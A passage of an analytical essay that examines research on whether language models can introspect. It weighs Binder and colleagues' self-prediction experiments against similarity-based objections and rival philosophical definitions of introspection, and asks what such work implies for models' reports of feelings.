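Song and colleagues tested 21 open-source models, with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Some pairs were near twins that differed only in the random starting point of their training. In the first experiment, the models compared pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The researchers measured a model's preference directly, from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

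ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model about the sentences, for example which was better English, and calculated a corresponding score, ΔMeta, from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. If a model can introspect on its own probabilities, its ΔMeta should track its own ΔDirect more closely than it tracks the ΔDirect of a very similar model. The analysis used 294 of the 1,048 sentence pairs, excluding those on which nearly all the models agreed.

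For every pairing of models A and B, including each model with itself, Song and colleagues calculated the correlation between A's ΔMeta and B's ΔDirect. They then used a regression to predict this correlation from how similar the models' direct scores were and how the models were related. The baseline was each model paired with itself, so introspection would give the other relationships negative coefficients. But the coefficients for models from the same family and for unrelated models were both 0.05. Near twins, and pairs of a base model and its instruction-trained version, did not differ significantly from the baseline. Similarity predicted the correlation, with a coefficient of 0.10.

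The regression assumes that the correlation rises in a straight line with similarity, and a model paired with itself is at the very end of that line, so the positive coefficients don't mean that a model's scores correlate better with an unrelated model's than with its own. A simpler analysis avoided this assumption by using only the type of relationship. In that analysis, only unrelated models did significantly worse than the model itself, and the difference was just 0.03. Even a model's own two scores were weakly correlated, at no more than 0.25.

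In the second experiment, models had to choose between two words to continue a text. The texts came from four sets of 1,000 items each: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The last two sets have no right answers, so models can't agree on them simply by both being correct. Song and colleagues again found no same-model effect in any set.

Song and colleagues did not finetune their models for self-prediction, and Binder and his coauthors found a clear advantage only after finetuning. The two teams' results therefore agree where they overlap, and the null result does not cover finetuned models. Song and colleagues also accept that larger, closed models might behave differently. But their objection still applies to the original experiment, which never compared M1 with a nearly identical model. The closest pair it included was GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

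In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers finetuned various models to explain the internal workings of a target model, including what its internal features represent. For all three kinds of explanation tested, the target model explained itself better than other models did, including more capable ones. Rephrasing can't easily account for this, because the questions are about the target's internals, not the answer to a prompt.

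Similarity between a model and its target might produce the advantage. The same study found that models gave better explanations the more they resembled their target. A sceptic can reply that models with the same architecture have similar internal representations, which would make a target easier to explain whether or not the explainer has access to itself. This reply is more plausible because the explainer in the self-explanation case was a finetuned copy describing the original model. But Binder and colleagues had expected a benefit of this kind. They argued that a model probably already has representations that help it interpret its own internal states, while an outsider would have to learn them. If they are right, similarity may be part of how privileged access works.

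Later comparisons have the same difficulty. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer. But the other model always came from a different family, so either self-knowledge or family resemblance could explain the result. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, describes a contrary result in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature than at predicting other models'.

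In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic treats self-prediction as suggestive of introspection, but notes that most earlier studies did not examine models' internal activity, which leaves open how a model's claims about itself relate to its internal states. In the dispute over similarity, Binder and his coauthors measured answers, and Song and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers. Neither measurement can show whether a model represents "Fuji" as its own response or simply arrives at "Fuji".

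## Whether the paper's definition captures introspection

Binder and colleagues define introspection as a model's ability to access facts about itself that "cannot be derived (logically or inductively)" from its training data alone. This definition leaves the mechanism open, so they do not have to determine how a model arrives at "Fuji".

### The definition and the test

It is infeasible in practice to prove that a fact cannot be derived from a vast body of text, so Binder et al. use a test with two conditions. Under this test, a model M1 knows a fact by introspection if it reports the fact correctly when asked and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not.

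Binder and colleagues give two examples of facts that do not qualify as introspection. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" resembles the answers in the experiments, but many models can work it out. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is about the model itself, but probably appears in its finetuning data or its prompt. The October 2024 version of the paper adds a borderline case, "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication". If the training data contained much negative feedback on the model's multiplication, another model could draw the same conclusion from that data. Without such feedback, the knowledge could be introspective.

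Suppose M1 predicts the second character of its answer to 9 × 4 the same way it predicts the second character of the next country, by working out the answer and reading off the character. The definition then oddly counts its prediction about "Togo" as introspection but not its prediction about "36", only because other models also answer "36". But someone who notices a headache is introspecting even if everyone else in the room has one too.

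The experiments also depart from the test in two ways. First, M2 was trained on examples of M1's behaviour instead of M1's full training data, and the authors assume the two are roughly equivalent for this task. Second, the test requires M2 to be stronger than M1, which was not always the case. GPT-4o is stronger than Llama 70B, so that pairing meets the requirement, but no model in the study was clearly stronger than GPT-4o. Having Llama predict GPT-4o is a useful control for general ability, but it does not meet this requirement.

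The test treats facts one at a time, so a lucky guess can pass it. If M1 guesses "o" and happens to be right while M2 guesses "a", the fact meets both clauses. The experiments improve on the test in this respect by comparing average accuracy over many prompts.

In a footnote added in the ICLR version, Binder and colleagues concede that M2's failure is informative but does not prove that a fact is underivable. The ICLR version also calls the two clauses a "closely related criterion", whereas the 2024 version introduced them with "More precisely", as if they spelled out the definition. The ICLR abstract no longer describes introspective knowledge as originating from internal states. The opening question changed from whether models have self-knowledge that is not "inferable" from their training data to whether they have self-knowledge that is not "easily inferred" from it.

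All these changes weaken the claim. But both versions state in bold that language models can acquire knowledge that "cannot be inferred from their training data", which is more than the footnote supports.

### Whether anything could qualify

A commenter on the authors' forum post objected that a model is derived from its training data. Anyone with the data could in principle retrain the model and run it, so every fact about its outputs follows from the data and nothing could be introspective. The commenter worried that the definition sounded like an appeal to magic, and asked whether the authors meant facts that nobody can derive quickly, for example without training a new model.

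The authors replied that training also involves chance, including the random starting values of a network's weights, so the data alone do not determine the model. They granted that someone who knew the starting weights could reproduce the model with enough time and computing power. They added that their M2 falls well short of that, and that they meant facts one can learn only by reference to the model itself.

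The appeal to chance makes the definition possible to satisfy, but for the wrong reason. Suppose Meta retrained Llama from many different starting weights and every copy also answered "Togo". The training data would then determine the answer, so Llama's correct prediction would no longer count as introspection, even though nothing inside Llama had changed.

The commenter's practical reading works better. On that reading, a fact is introspective if working it out from outside is much harder than asking the model. Binder and colleagues come close to this when they note, in discussing honesty, that retraining a frontier model to find out what it knows is often infeasible. But a practical definition has to specify how much work the outsider may do and whether the outsider may run the model, and their definition specifies neither.

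### Mental, one's own and current

In an appendix, Binder and his coauthors argue that their work is compatible with three conditions that most accounts of introspection share, which they take from an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Introspection must be about mental states, it must yield knowledge only of one's own mind, and the states must be current or very recent.

Binder et al. admit that their definition covers more than mental facts. But they argue that a model's behaviour depends entirely on the prompt, not on outside events, so facts about that behaviour are either mental or closely grounded in mental facts. By that reasoning, facts about a pocket calculator's output would also be mental or closely grounded in mental facts, because its output depends entirely on what someone types in. The claim is more plausible for some properties of behaviour than for others.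 Whether a model would choose to raise prices may reflect a preference, if models have preferences, but the second letter of its answer "Togo" has little to do with anything mental.

For the first-person condition, Binder and his coauthors rely on the comparison with M2, since only M1 can report the fact. But Schwitzgebel's condition is about the method, and self-simulation can also be used to predict others. People often predict what someone else will do by imagining what they would do themselves, and Binder suggested in the forum discussion that a model might do the same when predicting text from a similar model. The cross-trained models seem to have done this. If M1 and M2 use the same method, and it works better for M1 only because M1 is predicting itself, then the method is not distinctively first-person.

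Zakharova raises a related problem in *Missing the Subject*. Someone who feels a pain cannot be mistaken about whose pain it is, which philosophers call immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova argues that language models lack this immunity because they base their self-reports on information that could equally support a judgement about another system. M2 illustrates this well, since it did about equally well whether the questions said "you" or "another model", although the wording might affect M1's performance more.

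Zakharova also argues that introspection needs a subject that persists over time, which current models lack. This argument is less convincing as an objection to self-prediction, because a person with severe amnesia can still report a headache, and a single forward pass may be long enough for an equally brief report.

Hypothetical behaviour is hardest to reconcile with the requirement that the state be current. When researchers ask M1 what it would say after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", it has not yet named a country. Perhaps the current state is M1's standing tendency to say "Togo". Binder and his coauthors make a similar claim about fixed properties such as values, holding that a model introspects on the value as it is now and not on a memory of it. Zakharova explains that the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish also count persisting states as current, even when they are not active at the moment.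 But one of Binder's coauthors had said that a model may have no privileged access to standing tendencies such as shyness.

Alternatively, the current state could be the "Togo" that M1 computes while answering the hypothetical question. That state is certainly current, but the question was about M1's answer in a separate conversation. M1 would be reporting a simulated answer, and the report would be true of that conversation only if the simulation matched it.

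Binder and his coauthors also argue that M1 cannot be relying on memory, because a transformer remembers only its training data and the current conversation, and M2 has access to both. This is true of M2 as they define it, but in their experiments M2 had only a sample of M1's behaviour.

### One case under rival criteria

Suppose the self-simulation account is right, and M1 internally computes "Togo" as what it would say and then outputs "o". Researchers have proposed several criteria for introspection, which differ on whether this case qualifies.

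Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose what they call a lightweight definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. They do not require privileged access, and they mention internal simulation as one way people may come to know their own minds. M1 meets this definition because the "Togo" it computes leads to the "o". But a model that has merely dropped the hypothetical framing could meet it for the same reason, so the definition does not distinguish the two accounts.

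Their own examples come from Google's Gemini models. When they asked Gemini for a poem about elephants and a description of its creative process, it wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times. They don't count this as introspection, because they see it as an imitation of how people talk about writing. They accept a second case, in which Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then reported whether its sampling temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, described the sentence as simple and factual, and answered "LOW". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" and answered "HIGH". The temperature affected the sentence, and the sentence affected the report, so the report was causally connected to the temperature.

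Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think introspection requires more than an accurate report caused by the internal state it describes. All three people who wrote the model-similarity study also worked on this paper. In their example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever is a cause of the report, but reading a thermometer is not introspection. Song and colleagues propose that a process is introspective only if it gives information about internal states more reliably than any process a third party without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less.

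To test the Gemini example, they asked two GPT models and two newer Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from *World of Warcraft*). They varied the temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. In a second study, models judging their own temperature did no better than other models judging it from the same prompt and sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

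This is strong evidence against treating the temperature reports as introspection, but weak evidence about introspection in general. Sampling applies the temperature to the network's output after each forward pass, so the network can detect it only through the words sampled. Reports about a state inside the network would be a fairer test of introspection.

Self-simulation does poorly on this criterion because Song and colleagues allow the third party to prompt the model. An outsider who wants the second letter of M1's answer can give M1 the list of countries and look at what it writes. For such a short answer, this takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question, and it is almost always right, whereas M1's self-predictions are right about half the time. Read literally, then, the criterion excludes the behaviour that Binder and his coauthors measured. Song and colleagues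 do not draw this conclusion, and cite the Binder result as evidence of privileged self-access.

Singh and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the experiment with invented shopping preferences. They point out that the model has privileged access to its preferences compared with an observer who sees one conversation, but not compared with one who can sample many of its choices. In the 2024 version of their paper, Binder and colleagues acknowledged that anyone could simply run the model, but treated this as a limit on the practical value of their tasks.

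Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, give the outside observer less information. They call a model's access to a quantity strict if the model can recover it because its internal states encode it, while an observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot do so reliably. Self-simulation may meet this standard if the observer sees only the hypothetical question and M1's one-letter reply. It does not if the texts also include the direct conversation, because the observer can read "Togo" there.

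Their own experiment removes this ambiguity. A model repeats one fixed sentence for 50 turns and after each turn receives a score computed from its internal activity. It has to raise the score without being told what the score measures. Four open-weight models showed no reliable control, though some effects were statistically significant but small and inconsistent. But controlling an internal state is harder than reporting one, so this result does not count against self-prediction.

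Singh and colleagues argue that the privileged access self-simulation provides is not enough for introspection, because M1 gets the letter from an ordinary computation and need not represent that computation as its own. They compare this with sentiment analysis, which nobody calls introspection even though the model also uses its hidden states to label a text as positive or negative. To meet their criterion, a model would have to be more like a computer program that can obtain a description of the values in its memory as well as use them.

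They make this demand of claims that models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own states, and acknowledge that some philosophers think self-knowledge works less directly. On one such view, people who want to know whether they believe it will rain think about the weather, not their minds. A model that answers a question about itself by answering a question about countries does something similar. Ruthenis's rephrasing account therefore resembles one theory of how people get self-knowledge, even though it seemed to leave no room for it. But a person can go on to conclude "I believe it will rain", and the experiments do not show that M1 takes this further step.

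Singh and colleagues also admit that they have no direct test for second-order computation. A higher self-prediction score would not meet their criterion, because a model could reach any score through first-order computation.

### Learning about oneself by imagining

One of the authors defended self-simulation on the forum by comparing it to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to send it towards one. People who imagine themselves at the lever may learn something about their values, such as whether they care only about consequences. The author argued that even the simple strategy Ruthenis described could therefore lead to something worth calling introspection, provided that the model's prediction tracks its behaviour and the behaviour is informative about the model. Whether a model would recommend subscription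 fees is arguably informative in this way, unlike its answer when asked for the capital of France.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that simulation can never produce self-knowledge. But people in the trolley case learn about their values only when they draw a conclusion from what they imagined. A model that predicts it would choose the wealth-seeking option has not yet concluded that it tends to seek wealth. Binder and colleagues themselves note that models might predict their behaviour in concrete scenarios without being able to state their general objectives. The later finding that self-prediction training barely improved models' descriptions of their own tendencies suggests they were right to be cautious.

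People may also act differently from how they imagined they would. The paper cites an experiment by Bostyn and colleagues, who asked people how they would act in a moral dilemma and then confronted them with a real version one to two weeks later. Comparing predictions with behavior is easier with a model, which has no memory of its prediction when it faces the real prompt.

### Reports of feelings

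In 2024, Binder and colleagues speculated that if models could introspect, "we could simply ask a model if it is suffering". People currently presume that a model's answers to such questions are an artefact of its training data, and introspection would be another possible source. The ICLR version moves this discussion from the abstract and introduction to an appendix, where Binder and colleagues also write that language models presumably do not have emotions or conscious experience.

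A forum critic rejected the inference from self-prediction to feelings, arguing that a model would have to predict its own internal processes, not just its external behaviour, to support it. Binder called this a fair point and said the team did not want to claim that all self-reports by models are true. He defended the narrower claim that the findings make self-reports a more promising subject for research. He argued that reports of sentience would be less likely to be informative if models had shown no special access to themselves.

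That is reasonable up to a point, but how far it holds depends on whether the ability generalises. Another commenter pointed out that researchers cannot check the answers in the cases that matter most. The commenter added that letting a model call itself would make the self-prediction tasks trivial but would not help with questions about its welfare. Binder and his colleagues hope to train models on questions with checkable answers and have the ability carry over to questions without them. So far, it has mostly failed to carry over even to other questions that researchers can check.

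The paper's definition does not fill this gap. It requires M1 to report a fact correctly, and there is no agreed way to establish whether a report of suffering is correct. The comparison with M2 cannot establish this either, because a model could be the only one that claims to suffer and still be wrong. The comparison is more useful for ruling reports out. If M2, trained on the same descriptions of human suffering, gives the same report when asked about M1, then M1's report is not evidence of anything beyond the training data.
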